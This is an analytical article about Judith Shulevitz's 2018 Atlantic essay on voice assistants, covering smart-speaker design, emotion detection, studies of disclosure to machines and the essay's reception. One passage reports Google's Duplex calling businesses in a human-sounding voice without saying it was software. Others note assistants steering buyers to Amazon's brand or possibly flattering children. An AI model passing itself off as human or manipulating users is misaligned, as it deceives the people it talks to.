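# Judith Shulevitz's "Alexa, Should We Trust You?": its claims, its reception and its predictions

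## What the article reported, and the designers' case for voice assistants

"Alexa, Should We Trust You?" is a long magazine essay by the American critic Judith Shulevitz about voice assistants, the software that takes spoken requests and answers them aloud. The familiar ones in 2018 were Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. Many people used them through a smart speaker, an internet-connected loudspeaker with microphones, such as the Amazon Echo or Google Home. Shulevitz interviewed the people who designed these products and came away partly charmed. She argued that people trust and confide in a machine with a voice in a way they don't with a screen, and so its makers could gain considerable power over their users' feelings.

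The Atlantic put the essay on the cover of its November 2018 issue as "Alexa, How Will You Change Us?", the title also used in CBS News' *How will digital assistants like Alexa or Siri change us?* A copy that the University of Scranton gave its incoming students has "Alexa, Should We Trust You?" above the text and the cover title in the web address. The essay was online well before the issue date, since Hmm Daily (2018) published a critic's reply to it on 10 October and BGR (2018) ran a news item drawn from it the same day. Pocket, a service for saving and sharing articles, also carries the full text.

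Shulevitz had been science editor of The New Republic and deputy editor of New York Magazine, according to a biography at Thrive Global. Two of her earlier works help explain her interests in the Atlantic essay. *The Sabbath World* (2010), about the Jewish and Christian day of rest, shares the essay's concern for silence and time alone. In a 2014 New Republic essay, she described her ten-year-old daughter asking Siri about the meaning of life and then "firing" it, and asked what would become of children who grew up among talking machines.

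### How a smart speaker worked in 2018

The speaker itself did little of the processing. Amazon (2018) described the steps in a letter to two US senators that July. The microphones fed a short temporary memory, which the device continuously overwrote, while a program on the device checked the sound for the wake word ("Alexa" or one of three alternatives). If the program detected a match, the device opened an audio stream to Amazon's servers, beginning a fraction of a second before the wake word. The servers used far more computing power to check for the wake word again, and cut the stream if they could not find it. Otherwise, one system turned the audio into text and a second identified the request. Amazon kept the recording until the customer deleted it.

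Amazon Science's *How Alexa is learning to converse more naturally* explains the three kinds of labels that the second system gave each request. The "domain" is the kind of application the request needs, the "intent" is what that application should do, and the "slots" are the details it needs to do it. For "How far is it to Redmond?" the domain is maps, the intent is measuring a distance, and Redmond fills the destination slot.

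Outside companies could add their own applications to Alexa, which Amazon called skills. There were more than 40,000 by April 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon plans new AI features for Alexa to enable more natural interactions* (2018). Shulevitz's essay opens with one, "Baby Lullaby", that apparently went wrong. For a few days after she turned it on, Alexa ended unrelated exchanges by whispering "Sweet dreams". She guessed that a stray line of code had attached itself to other skills, but admitted that part of her wanted to believe Alexa meant it.

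Voice assistants relied on scripts for small talk. Dumaine (2018), in an October report for Fortune titled *It Might Get Loud*, found that asking them for an opinion or a longer conversation usually produced a prewritten joke or an admission of ignorance. The comforting replies that Shulevitz quotes were also composed in advance by a writer and selected by the software.

Follow-up questions were much harder. Rohit Prasad, the head scientist on Alexa's AI team, told Shulevitz that the biggest obstacle was context. If someone asks whether the Spurs are playing tonight, Alexa has to choose between a basketball team in San Antonio and a football club in London. If the next question is "When is their next home game?", Alexa has to connect "their" with the team it has just chosen. Amazon called this contextual carryover.

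Part of the trouble was that different skills could label the same information differently. Suppose a customer asks how far it is to Redmond and then asks for Indian restaurants "there". The mapping skill might have stored Redmond under "Town", while the restaurant skill uses "City". *Contextual Slot Carryover for Disparate Schemas* (Naik, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) recasts the problem as a separate decision about each detail mentioned so far. A neural network scores how likely the new request is to need that detail, using the recent remarks on both sides, the inferred intent of the latest one and how long ago the detail came up. Amazon Science reported a gain of roughly 9 percent over a strong set of hand-written rules, on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken carryovers.

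Shulevitz mentions this next to a simpler feature that is easy to confuse with it. She wrote that Alexa had learned that spring to take a follow-up question without a second wake word. That feature was Follow-Up Mode, which, as MacRumors (2018) reported in March, kept the device listening for five seconds after a reply. Amazon was still phasing in the separate ability to work out what "their" referred to.

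The devices failed often enough to become a running joke in the essay. Shulevitz's sister-in-law would ask for Beethoven and get "Eleanor Rigby", and after two years of quarrelling with her Echo she shut it in a closet. In a video that spread on YouTube, a toddler asks for what is probably "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" and Alexa offers him pornography. Shulevitz put the odds of a botched request at about even, but this was an impression, and she offered no count to support it. A Google engineer gave Dumaine a much better figure, saying the company's voice engine responded with 95% accuracy, up from 80% in 2013. Dumaine adds that the systems reached this level only on simple questions, which probably explains much of the gap between the two figures.

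A more serious failure than playing the wrong song occurred in May 2018, when an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon told the senators that Alexa had mistaken a word in the conversation for its wake word, and what followed for a request to send a message. Alexa asked aloud "To whom?" and matched some background talk to a name in the contact list. It then asked the couple to confirm the name, and interpreted more background talk as "right". The spoken confirmation was meant to prevent accidental messages, but it depended on the same speech recognition that had caused the error. Amazon said it knew of fewer than ten complaints of this type, among billions of requests a month. Shulevitz wrote that the company's explanation did not make her feel much better.

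### The case for voice

When Amazon asked Toni Reid to join the Echo team in 2014, before the product was on sale, she could not see why anyone would want a speaker that did what a phone already did. Reid, the vice president in charge of what Amazon called the Alexa Experience, changed her mind after putting one in her kitchen. Her daughters, aged 10 and 7, started chatting to it at once, and the family began listening to music again after years without it. Shulevitz knew that such a story from an Amazon executive deserved some suspicion, but she believed it because she had changed her own mind in the same way.

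Reid thought the Echo had made the difference by freeing the hands. Its microphones could pick out speech from across a room, so a person could cook or tidy up while asking for the weather or ordering toilet paper. She called this "frictionless", a word Shulevitz heard repeatedly from designers, meaning an interaction with no typing, no tapping and no phone to unlock. Shulevitz distrusted the word. She cites the urbanist Adam Greenfield, who argued in *Radical Technologies* that friction is removed in order to eliminate the moment of reflection between wanting a thing and buying it. Reid's and Greenfield's accounts do not really conflict, because ordering toilet paper without a click can be convenient and still remove a chance to think again.

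Prasad called Alexa an "action engine" rather than a search engine because it picks one result instead of returning a list. For someone with wet hands who wants to know what time a film starts, one answer is better than ten links. But it also moves the choice from the customer to the company, which is why Shulevitz thought trust mattered so much here. As an example, Prasad told Dumaine that a customer who asks for batteries will get the kind they bought before, and that for someone who has never bought any, "we will suggest Amazon's brand, of course."

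Shulevitz cites a 2018 survey by National Public Radio and Edison Research in which close to half of the parents who had recently bought a smart speaker said they had done so to cut down on screen time at home. Her daughter-in-law was one such parent. Her two-year-old took the sight of a computer screen as a sign that it was time for television, and the Echo played music without one. Catrin Morris, a mother of two in Washington, threatened every week to throw Alexa in the trash, but she found that it helped her keep phones off the dinner table. Shulevitz gives no figures on whether children spent less time with screens after their parents bought the speakers.

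Shulevitz also describes the companies' commercial motives. Amazon and Google had discounted their speakers so steeply in the 2017 holiday season that industry observers suspected they were losing money on every unit. The company that won the market could tie appliance makers and customers to its own system, much as Microsoft had done with personal computers in the 1990s.

### Writing a personality

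Amazon and Google both employed "personality teams" to decide how their assistants should talk. Reid wanted Alexa to be "smart, humble, sometimes funny". Ryan Germick, who led the work at Google, told VentureBeat that his team aimed for something like a quirky, nerdy librarian. Engineers at both companies also had the talking computer from *Star Trek* in mind as a model. Google code-named its project Majel, after the actress who voiced that computer.

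The designers planned a personality for the voice because they believed it would otherwise have an unplanned one. James Giangola, a linguist who worked on the character of Google Assistant, makes this argument in Google Design's *Conversation Design*. He cites a 1975 study in which teachers judged eight fictional students from a piece of written work, a photograph and a recording of speech. The impression from the recording, good or bad, outweighed the opposite impression from the other two. The study shows how much listeners infer from very little speech, but the teachers thought they were judging real children, so it does not show that people treat a talking speaker the same way.

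Giangola wrote a life story for the Assistant's character to help the actress who recorded its voice. The character comes from Colorado, which he chose because the region has no distinctive accent. She is the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, won $100,000 on a children's edition of *Jeopardy*, once worked for a late-night television satirist and enjoys kayaking. When a colleague asked how anyone could sound as if they liked kayaking, Giangola waited for an audition to finish and asked him whether the candidate had sounded energetic enough to go kayaking, and the colleague admitted that she had not.

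He showed Shulevitz the details of the work with the example of a traveller who asks to book a flight for June 31. The machine has to contradict the customer and still sound natural. In his first recording it replies, "There are only 30 days in June." The reply is correct and grammatical but sounds stiff, because English speakers expect a sentence to begin with what both sides already know and to end, with some stress, on what is new. The traveller has just said "June", yet the reply puts it at the end, where a listener expects new information. The second recording, "Actually, June has only 30 days," puts the month early and the number of days last. The "actually" signals that a correction is coming.

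Google Design adds that a reply that opens with the old information tells the customer what the machine heard. Someone who had actually asked for July 31 would catch the mistake as soon as the voice said "June".

Emma Coats, whom Google had hired from the animation studio Pixar, was responsible for what the Assistant could claim about itself. Her first rule was that it should be able to speak like a person but "should never pretend to be one". If a user asked for its favourite ice cream, it might reply that you can't go wrong with Neapolitan, which answers in the spirit of the question without claiming to have eaten any. Amazon's writers took a similar approach. The company told Shulevitz that a million people had proposed marriage to Alexa in 2017. Alexa's scripted refusal was that they were at different places in their lives, the user on Earth and Alexa in the cloud. Most of these people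 were presumably joking or curious to hear the reply, and the count doesn't separate them from anyone who was serious.

Other remarks were harder to answer with a joke. If a user mentioned feeling depressed, Alexa was scripted to express sympathy, say that the person was not alone, suggest talking to a friend or a doctor, and give a support organisation's telephone number. When Shulevitz told Google Assistant "I'm lonely", it said it wished it had arms to hug her, then offered a joke or some music. Alexa did not respond to insults, which was Amazon's policy for what it called "inappropriate engagement". Morris, whose daughters barked abuse at the device, was horrified.

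Coats's rule covers what an assistant says about itself but not how it sounds, and Giangola's job was to make it sound like a person. An assistant can therefore be mistaken for a human without claiming to be one, as Google showed at its annual developer conference in May 2018, when it presented Duplex, a system that makes telephone calls for its user. Google played two recordings, one of a female voice booking an appointment at a hair salon and the other of a male voice asking a restaurant about a table. The voices paused and said "um" and "mm-hmm", and neither of the women who answered realised that she was talking to software or asked whether she was. After many commentators objected, Google said that Duplex would always identify itself. Shulevitz saw a difference in consent, since the owner of an Echo has chosen to talk to a machine and the receptionists had not.

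### Listening for feeling

Neither Alexa nor Google Assistant could tell from a voice how its user felt, but Shulevitz visited people who were working on emotion detection. The field, also called affective computing, infers feelings from a voice, a face or a body. Rosalind Picard, the MIT engineer who named it, told her that most AI research dealt with the nouns and verbs of behaviour, while she wanted to capture the adverbs, such as whether a person snatches up a phone in anger or picks it up with pleasure. Affectiva, the Boston company that Picard co-founded in 2009, had started by analysing faces and hoped to sell carmakers a system that could detect when a driver was distracted or upset. It had recently hired Taniya Mishra to extend its work to speech.

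Computers could already measure pitch, volume and tempo, but they couldn't link those measurements to a mood, so Mishra's team supplied the link by hand. The team collected speech, mostly from web videos and a nonprofit that gathers recordings for research. Workers in Cairo listened and marked the emotion in each stretch, along with the giggles, grunts and pauses. Three to five of them had to agree on a label, and an hour of speech took up to 20 hours to label. With enough of these examples, a computer could begin to label new recordings itself, and the collection would grow much faster.

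Requiring listeners to agree filters out one listener's odd judgement. But the label still records how a speaker sounded to strangers in Cairo, so someone who hides sadness well will be labelled cheerful. Software that learns from such labels, and then produces more of them, cannot detect the mistake. Near the end of her essay, Shulevitz similarly doubts that any labelling process can capture the variety of human feeling. Björn Schuller, who works on the same problem at Imperial College London, gave her a reason to be less sceptical. He had taught machines to spot sarcasm by looking for a mismatch between words and tone, as when someone says "super" on learning that the car will be in the shop for another week.

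Mishra hoped for a car that listens. She imagined ranting to it on the drive home about everything that had gone wrong that day. The car would track her moods, and might remark that she always felt this way on a particular day of the week, or play the Pharrell Williams song that had cheered her up before. Unlike a spouse, she said, it would not stop paying attention or break off to make dinner. Shulevitz thought "assistant" was the wrong word for such a machine and called it a companion.

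## Why Shulevitz thought a voice invites trust, and what research shows

Shulevitz scatters her argument about voice across the essay. Put in order, it has five steps.

1. A voice signals that a person is nearby. Shulevitz quotes Walter Ong, a scholar of oral culture, who wrote that speech shows human beings to one another "as conscious interiors, as persons". Diana Van Lancker Sidtis, who studies speech and language at New York University, referred her to an essay about frogs, whose individual croaks told other frogs who and where they were. A human voice also carries information about its owner, such as sex, size and level of stress. Much of it lies in the prosody, meaning pitch, rhythm, tone and the other features of speech apart from the words.
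2. People cannot switch this response off for a machine. Clifford Nass, a pioneer in the study of how people treat computers, wrote that the brain takes every aspect of an utterance as meaningful. Recorded voices have existed for only about a century and a half, and Shulevitz argues that evolution has not prepared anyone for a voice without a person.
3. People feel less shame in front of a machine, so they tell it more. Her source here is Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist and psychologist at the University of Southern California. He told her that people talking to a machine do less "impression management", the work of controlling how others see them.
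4. A device that hears confessions, never forgets them and sits in the most private rooms of the house could gain "a remarkable power over our emotional lives".
5. That power belongs to a company with things to sell. Shulevitz put this most directly in a radio interview, BackStory's *Alexa, I’m lonely*, where she asked whether a bond with something that is "actually there to sell you stuff" would be dangerous.

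Her exchange with Google Assistant illustrates the first three steps. When she said "I'm lonely", it gave a scripted reply that it wished it had arms to hug her. She had told it more than once about a sense of emptiness that she would normally mention only to her therapist. She did not tell her husband, who "might take it the wrong way", which software can't do. She had also chosen a chipper young male voice that made her want to smile. Even when it read out the weather, she pictured a cute waiter who was also an actor. She wrote that she knew the voice was software, but that in another sense she didn't know it.

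Shulevitz found the reply "somewhat" comforting, but she does not report that Google used what she had told it or that she bought anything as a result. She predicts those last two steps for better machines.

Shulevitz also thought that the lack of a face might make a smart speaker more powerful. She writes that people control their voices less well than their faces, and that a fetus knows its mother's voice before it has seen her. She also mentions Freud, who had his patients lie facing away from him so that they could talk without watching his reactions. The Freud example fits her argument less well than the others. His patients did the talking, and not seeing their listener helped them, which is as much a reason to confide in a notebook as in a smart speaker.

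### Buying, silence and children

Shulevitz raises three more fears in the essay that do not depend on confession. One builds on Greenfield's point that "frictionless" buying leaves no time to reflect. She pictured a "capitalist prison" of consumers held captive by their own whims, like the giant babyish humans in the film *Wall-E*. In the BackStory interview she went further and imagined an assistant that could almost anticipate a wish. But a saved credit card and a "buy" button also remove reflection, so the argument applies to easy purchasing in general. It is somewhat stronger for voice, because a buyer who orders by speaking may have nothing to look at and compare.

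She also feared that a house full of sociable machines would leave people less of the silence and solitude in which they think original thoughts and do creative work, but she gave no evidence. The owner of a speaker that waits for its wake word can stay silent, and her example of people who can't bear a moment of boredom was her teenage children with their smartphones. The fear makes more sense for the companions she expected later, which would have reasons to start conversations themselves.

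Her third fear was for children. She expected even emotionally skilled assistants to give somewhat canned replies. Children who grew up with such replies might adopt a "mass-produced interiority" and become worse at naming and understanding their own intuitions. An assistant designed to keep the mood light might also flatter them, or change the subject when feelings became intense, where a good friend would offer tough love. Shulevitz cited no study of children here and acknowledged that she might be wrong.

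Shulevitz proposes no law or design standard. She keeps the microphone on her iPhone turned off and unplugs her smart speakers when she doesn't plan to use them for a while. These habits help against eavesdropping, but they would not have prevented the "I'm lonely" exchange, because she was talking to the Assistant on purpose.

### Confiding in a machine

Two of her mechanisms conflict. People confess to a machine because they believe nobody is there to judge them, but they feel close to a voice because it seems to come from a person. If a machine became convincing enough, people might feel ashamed to confess to it too.

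Gratch's remark matches an experiment he ran with Gale Lucas and others. *It's Only a Computer*, their 2014 conference report, describes recruiting 239 people through Craigslist for a health interview with a "virtual human", an animated figure on a screen that asked questions aloud, nodded and made sympathetic remarks. The researchers told some participants that the figure was fully automated, and told the others that a person in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied who was really in control, so some people who believed they had a human audience were talking to software, and vice versa.

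The researchers excluded sessions in which the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed, along with participants who later gave the wrong answer about who had been in control. That left 154 people, 77 in each group. The researchers dropped nine more sessions because the automated system had failed. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer averaged 16.54 on a scale of fear of negative evaluation, compared with 18.61 for those who believed a person was watching. The averages for impression management were 56.29 and 59.76. Who was really in control made no difference to either score. The researchers reported the difference in fear of negative evaluation as 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply about half that, a fairly modest effect.

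These scores come from questionnaires about how people had felt. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* describes the journal version of the study, which also looked at behaviour. An outside observer rated how openly people answered sensitive questions, and those who thought no human was watching showed more intense sadness on their faces. Gratch was presumably referring to this sadness when he told Shulevitz that depressed people show a machine more sadness.

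But the experiment did not test the effect of voice, because everyone heard the same interviewer and answered aloud. Participants differed only in whether they believed people were listening. One who believed so complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." By the same logic, an Echo owner who suspects that someone at Amazon might hear the recordings can be expected to say less.

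Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, argued that a virtual interviewer could combine the privacy of a form with the rapport of a conversation. They tested 29 National Guard members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, though technical failures reduced the sample to 24. Each person answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on the official military form, on an anonymous version and in a spoken interview with the virtual human. Participants reported more symptoms in the interview than on either form. In a second, larger sample, the interview's advantage over the anonymous form only approached statistical significance.

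So people can feel that they have company and still feel that they have privacy, at least in one short session. But the interview differed from the form in several ways at once. It had a face, a voice, sympathetic replies and slightly reworded questions, and people did it after they had already answered the anonymous form. Some evidence also suggests that the balance changes with time. Gratch and colleagues mention earlier work by Vardoulakis, in which patients who kept talking to a virtual human grew more concerned with making a good impression, while patients who used a text system grew less concerned. People use a household speaker over a long period, so the later sessions matter more for Shulevitz's argument than the first one does.

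A smart speaker combines a machine with a voice, and a 2012 survey experiment had already tested the two separately. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015), in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to answer 32 questions by voice or text message, asked by either a human interviewer or an automated system. Fifteen of the questions, on subjects such as drinking, sexual partners and exercise, had potentially embarrassing answers.

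People admitted more to the automated system than to the human interviewers, as Gratch would predict. They also admitted more by text than by voice, and the two effects were independent. In the text interviews, 46.4% said they had smoked more than 100 cigarettes in their lives, against 36.6% in the voice interviews. For exercising less than once a week, the figures were 25.4% and 12.9%. The researchers suggest this is because texters don't have to feel the presence of an interviewer or say the embarrassing thing aloud. Answering a survey as a volunteer is very different from talking to Google Assistant when lonely, and the texters only had to type a single character. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if a voice in itself drew out confessions.

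### Hearing other people's feelings

Shulevitz also cites a 2017 study in *American Psychologist*, Kraus (2017), *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, to show that people who talk without seeing each other are more empathetic. According to Neuroscience News' *Best Way to Recognize Emotion in Others*, Michael Kraus ran five experiments with more than 1,800 people in the United States. Participants either joined or observed a conversation, and they could listen, look or do both. Those who only listened were better on average at identifying what the other people felt. In one condition, a computerized voice read out a transcript, to remove the usual emotional tone.

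The advantage of only listening was probably small. When Kraus used another measure of accuracy in his supplementary analyses, three of the five experiments showed no significant difference between only listening and listening while looking. A comment, *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), reanalysed all five experiments and concluded that the benefit was too small to matter in practice.

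Even a large effect would not have supported Shulevitz's argument much, because Kraus measured how accurately people read the feelings of others, not whether they trusted a voice, confided in it or did what it suggested. His finding is more relevant to the engineers she met who were trying to detect emotion from speech, since it suggests that people can pick up a good deal of emotional information without seeing a face.

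### A someone or a box

Shulevitz's claim that people can't help responding socially to a machine comes from the "computers are social actors" theory, which Nass and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (Seymour and Van Kleek, 2021) summarises the early experiments, in which people sometimes applied social rules and gender stereotypes to computers while fully aware that they were machines. Nass and Youngme Moon later attributed this to habit, arguing that people have practised social behaviour so thoroughly that they produce it without thinking.

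People still become attached to things they know are machines. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who turned to conversational AI when they were lonely or upset and found the conversations emotionally significant, even though they knew they were artificial. It is harder to tell whether this response is as automatic as Shulevitz thought.

Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *“Phantom Friend” or “Just a Box with Information”*, give the best reason to doubt it. They put Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83 for three weeks. None had used a voice assistant before, and six lived alone. The researchers interviewed each person four times, phoned them daily and read the logs of their requests to Alexa.

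All seven participants called Alexa "she" at some point, but the pronoun was weak evidence that they thought of it as a person. One woman said "her" because saying the name would have woken the device. The same people called Alexa a friend or company on some occasions and a machine or an object on others. One woman said it was just an object while it sat idle, but she could think of it as a person when it answered her. A man who first described it as a companion was calling it "a good object to have" by the end. Another participant felt odd about talking to a machine at first and later called it an invisible friend.

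Alexa's voice was the same throughout, so the voice alone cannot explain these changes. Responsiveness mattered a great deal. Alexa's chat feature asked questions without seeming to listen to the answers, and one participant compared using it to talking to a program. Loneliness also mattered, as with one woman who used to say goodnight to her neighbours in her building's lobby but liked having Alexa say it once she was back in her rooms and ready for bed.

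Pradhan and colleagues conclude that treating the device as a person is neither mindless nor automatic, because people actively draw on what they know about human conversation. Their claim that it isn't mindless is open to question. Five of the seven participants said "please" or "thank you" to Alexa, and one put this down to her mother's training, which is the kind of habit Nass had in mind. Seven people can't settle the theory, but they do show that a person can move in and out of the response that Shulevitz said evolution had left her unable to control.

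*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests that the user's own needs also matter. It describes a controlled study in which using a chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But people who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

Seymour and Van Kleek come closest to testing the link between closeness and commercial trust. They surveyed 500 British owners of voice assistants, 328 of whom used Alexa, with questions adapted from research on human relationships. Alexa users who felt closer to it also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.58), and those who trusted Alexa tended to trust Amazon (0.48). Shulevitz would predict this pattern, but it could just as well arise because people who already trusted Amazon bought its speaker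 and got on well with it. Trust was no higher among people who had owned the device for longer, which does not fit well with the idea that owners gradually come to trust an assistant. Few respondents showed much tenderness, and the statement "I feel guilty when asking too much of Alexa" scored an average of 1.9 out of 7.

### Voice against text

The most direct test of voice came in 2025, with a chatbot far better at conversation than anything Shulevitz had used. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, randomly assigned people to text, a neutral and professional voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also varied whether people discussed personal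 subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use. Emotional dependence included distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers had registered their questions in advance, including whether an engaging voice would leave people more or less lonely and dependent than text.

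People spent more time with the voice versions, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 with text. But when the researchers adjusted for time spent, both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely than the text group and less emotionally dependent. The coefficients for loneliness were -0.04 for the neutral voice and -0.03 for the engaging one, compared with 0.88 for initial loneliness, so voice explained very little. The effect on dependence was larger for the engaging voice (-0.11) than for the neutral one (-0.07), the reverse of what Shulevitz would have expected.

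The advantage faded among people who used the chatbot more each day. Compared with heavy users of text, heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people and showed more problematic use. In all the groups, people who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use it for longer, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Adjusting for time also hides part of voice's effect, because voice was one of the reasons people stayed longer. A company that wanted more of its users' time would still have a reason to give its chatbot a voice.

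Text users also disclosed more about themselves than voice users did. People who heard the engaging voice shared more facts and thoughts than those who heard the neutral one, but no more feelings. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, especially in public places, and that people who read a reply can imagine whatever voice suits them. An AI model scored the disclosures in what the researchers call an exploratory analysis, so this result is weaker than the ones for loneliness and dependence. But it agrees with what Schober and colleagues found in surveys more than a decade earlier.

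These results are hard to attribute to sound, because the researchers made the two voices by giving ChatGPT different instructions, which changed what it said as well as how it said it. Their classifiers labelled 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The text chatbot also disclosed more "about itself", which may have encouraged users to do the same. People may have opened up to the text version because it wrote kinder replies.

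*Future You*, published in December 2025, also found little sign that voice has a special emotional effect. Participants talked to an AI version of their future selves by text, by voice or through an avatar, and the psychological outcomes were equivalent. But careers and business took up 52.6% of the text conversations, while people using voice talked more about family and life in general. This gives Shulevitz some support, since voice seems to have moved people towards more intimate subjects.

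A machine can also seem human without a voice. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023) reports a text-only experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot with a strongly human appearance than to one that looked less human or had no body, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

On present evidence, a voice keeps people talking for longer and may change what they talk about, but it does not make them confess more than text does. People seem to confide more when they believe no person is listening and when the replies seem to show understanding, and a typed conversation can supply both. The effect of voice alone will remain uncertain until someone runs the experiment that Fang and colleagues recommend, which varies the tone while keeping the words the same.

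## How the press, readers and technology critics responded

The traceable response to the essay is mostly radio and television interviews with Shulevitz, a handful of essays and blog posts, and use in teaching at some universities. Few people argued with it in print. The Atlantic does not appear to have published readers' letters about it, and neither Amazon nor Google appears to have replied in public.

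One company in the essay, Affectiva, did acknowledge it, in a short, neutral notice also titled *Alexa, Should We Trust You?* The notice lists the parts of the firm's work that Shulevitz covered and describes the essay as exploring themes such as whether people can trust voice assistants not to record them. The Benton Institute, an American communications policy organisation, headed its excerpt "Is Alexa Dangerous?" and chose lines about privacy and about one company locking in appliance makers and customers. Shulevitz covered both subjects fairly briefly. She thought most people already understood the dangers of data collection, and she gave much more space to feelings.

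### What Shulevitz added in interviews

Shulevitz discussed the roles that voice assistants might play in people's lives on Brian Lehrer's New York radio show on 12 October 2018 (WNYC, *A Long-Term Relationship With Your Smart Speaker*). She also talked to Doug Fabrizio of KUER in Salt Lake City, partly about Duplex, Google's telephone-calling system. The station repeated the programme on 1 January 2019. Its summary, RadioWest's *Alexa, Can We Trust You?*, describes her as confessing her loneliness to Alexa, although in the essay she confessed it to Google Assistant.

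Shulevitz was blunter on television than in print. Her essay predicted that assistants would become companions once they could respond to feelings, but on CBS News she said, "They're not just our assistants, they're our friends." She added that children put the devices in an odd category between alive and not alive, and had confessed things to them, though the essay gives no example of a child doing so. She also said she had started working on the subject because she herself would tell the device that she was lonely, then be shocked and wonder why she had done it.

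Shulevitz also made a stronger claim about emotion detection on BackStory, a history podcast from Virginia Humanities. She said that computers could already read feelings from voices, faces and bodies as well as people can, and sometimes better. She cited no test, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the essay's doubts about labelled recordings.

Shulevitz also gave BackStory a verdict that is not in her essay, which lists benefits and fears and at one point allows that she may be wrong. She told the podcast, "I think the downside outweighs the upside." She said this at the end of an answer about frictionlessness, so it is not quite a judgement on voice assistants as a whole, but her reasons went beyond easy shopping and attachment to a seller. She named convenience as the upside. Among the downsides, she also imagined an emotional bond with something connected to a government that had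 the power to persuade. The essay approaches this danger only indirectly, through Hitler's radio broadcasts and the disembodied dictator in Madeleine L'Engle's novel *A Wrinkle in Time*.

### In the classroom

The largest group of people who had to take a position on the essay was probably the class of 2023 at the University of Scranton in Pennsylvania, which used it for a writing placement exam. Students read the essay before their summer orientation, discussed it in small groups and then had about an hour to write 450 to 650 words on whether they shared Shulevitz's concerns, without phones, the web or notes. The result helped decide whether they took two semesters of first-year writing, one or none. Instructors would return to the essay later in the year with a new assignment, and students would reflect on what they had written at orientation.

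The university's instructions say Shulevitz recognises real benefits, such as less time in front of screens, but call the essay "essentially" a warning. They put the harm to people from living with the devices alongside surveillance and the sale of data. This summary is closer to her emphasis than Affectiva's notice or Benton's excerpt. The instructions also ask students to identify her evidence and say whether it persuaded them, which most published responses did not do.

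The University of Notre Dame's entry on *Alexa, Should We Trust You?* is part of a collection of technology ethics resources. Its short summary says Shulevitz warns that frictionlessness could be an existential threat. In the essay, that view is Adam Greenfield's. Shulevitz cites him with approval, but her own fears are mostly psychological.

### Whether worry is enough

The harshest criticism appeared on 10 October 2018, before most subscribers could have read the printed magazine. Tom Scocca probably wrote it, because he signed the Hmm Daily column "The Worst Thing We Read Yesterday" the next day and on many later dates.

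Hmm Daily's critic called Shulevitz's reporting "wide-ranging and thorough" and agreed that she was right to warn about deception, surveillance and speakers sold at deep discounts to get them into every home, but objected that she responded by worrying. The critic thought the technology industry had already shown that it did not care whether it killed people, and cited Facebook as proof. In the critic's account, Facebook presents itself as a way to keep in touch but works as a broadcasting and surveillance network, and its access to human feelings has damaged liberal democracies and helped bring about lynching and genocide in other countries. That same week, Facebook was entering the home with Portal, a device with Alexa built in.

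The critic argued that vague dread is far too weak a response to such a record, especially from a reader who keeps ordering paper towels through the speaker. The critic borrowed a complaint that Robert Warshow made about The New Yorker in 1947. Warshow thought the magazine gave educated readers "the most comfortable and least compromising attitude" toward capitalist society, one that let them feel intelligent and suitably melancholy without having to fight anything. Shulevitz's critic also objected on principle that packaging something non-human as human is inherently evil, and concluded that the only worthwhile way to talk to a smart speaker is with a hammer.

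The critic saw an obvious problem with this line of attack, because Shulevitz had chosen to record her own susceptibility. The critic conceded that using a writer's deliberately assembled evidence against her is among the worst forms of journalistic complaint, but then came close to doing so by asking whether it is enough to "ruefully confess" that the machines have got into one's head.

The confession helps her argument because, without it, a reader could suppose that only gullible people tell a speaker their troubles. Shulevitz had interviewed the engineers and knew that the reply was scripted. But this does not fully answer Warshow's complaint, which is about people who understand their situation perfectly well and let that understanding take the place of action. The critic has a point, since Shulevitz described a danger to the emotional lives of a whole generation and her own response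 was to turn off a microphone and unplug her speakers.

The hammer has the same limitation, because it is a more dramatic way of unplugging one device and leaves Amazon free to sell the next one. The comparison with Facebook is also weaker than the critic suggests. The harms in the piece came from a network that carried messages among very large numbers of people, while a smart speaker mostly answers one household at a time. Facebook's history is a good reason to distrust technology companies' assurances, but it is weaker evidence of what a talking speaker would do to its owner.

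A reader, Kraemer (2018), made a related but friendlier complaint in a December blog post, *Alexa is Not Your Friend*. He called the essay "great" but thought it dwelt on what assistants do for their owners and neglected what they do for Amazon and Google. He saw Alexa as a sales agent in the customer's home, not an assistant or a companion. In response to Shulevitz's point about discounts, he argued that if the companies lost money on each speaker, they were investing in sales, and customers who bought one were paying part of the cost.

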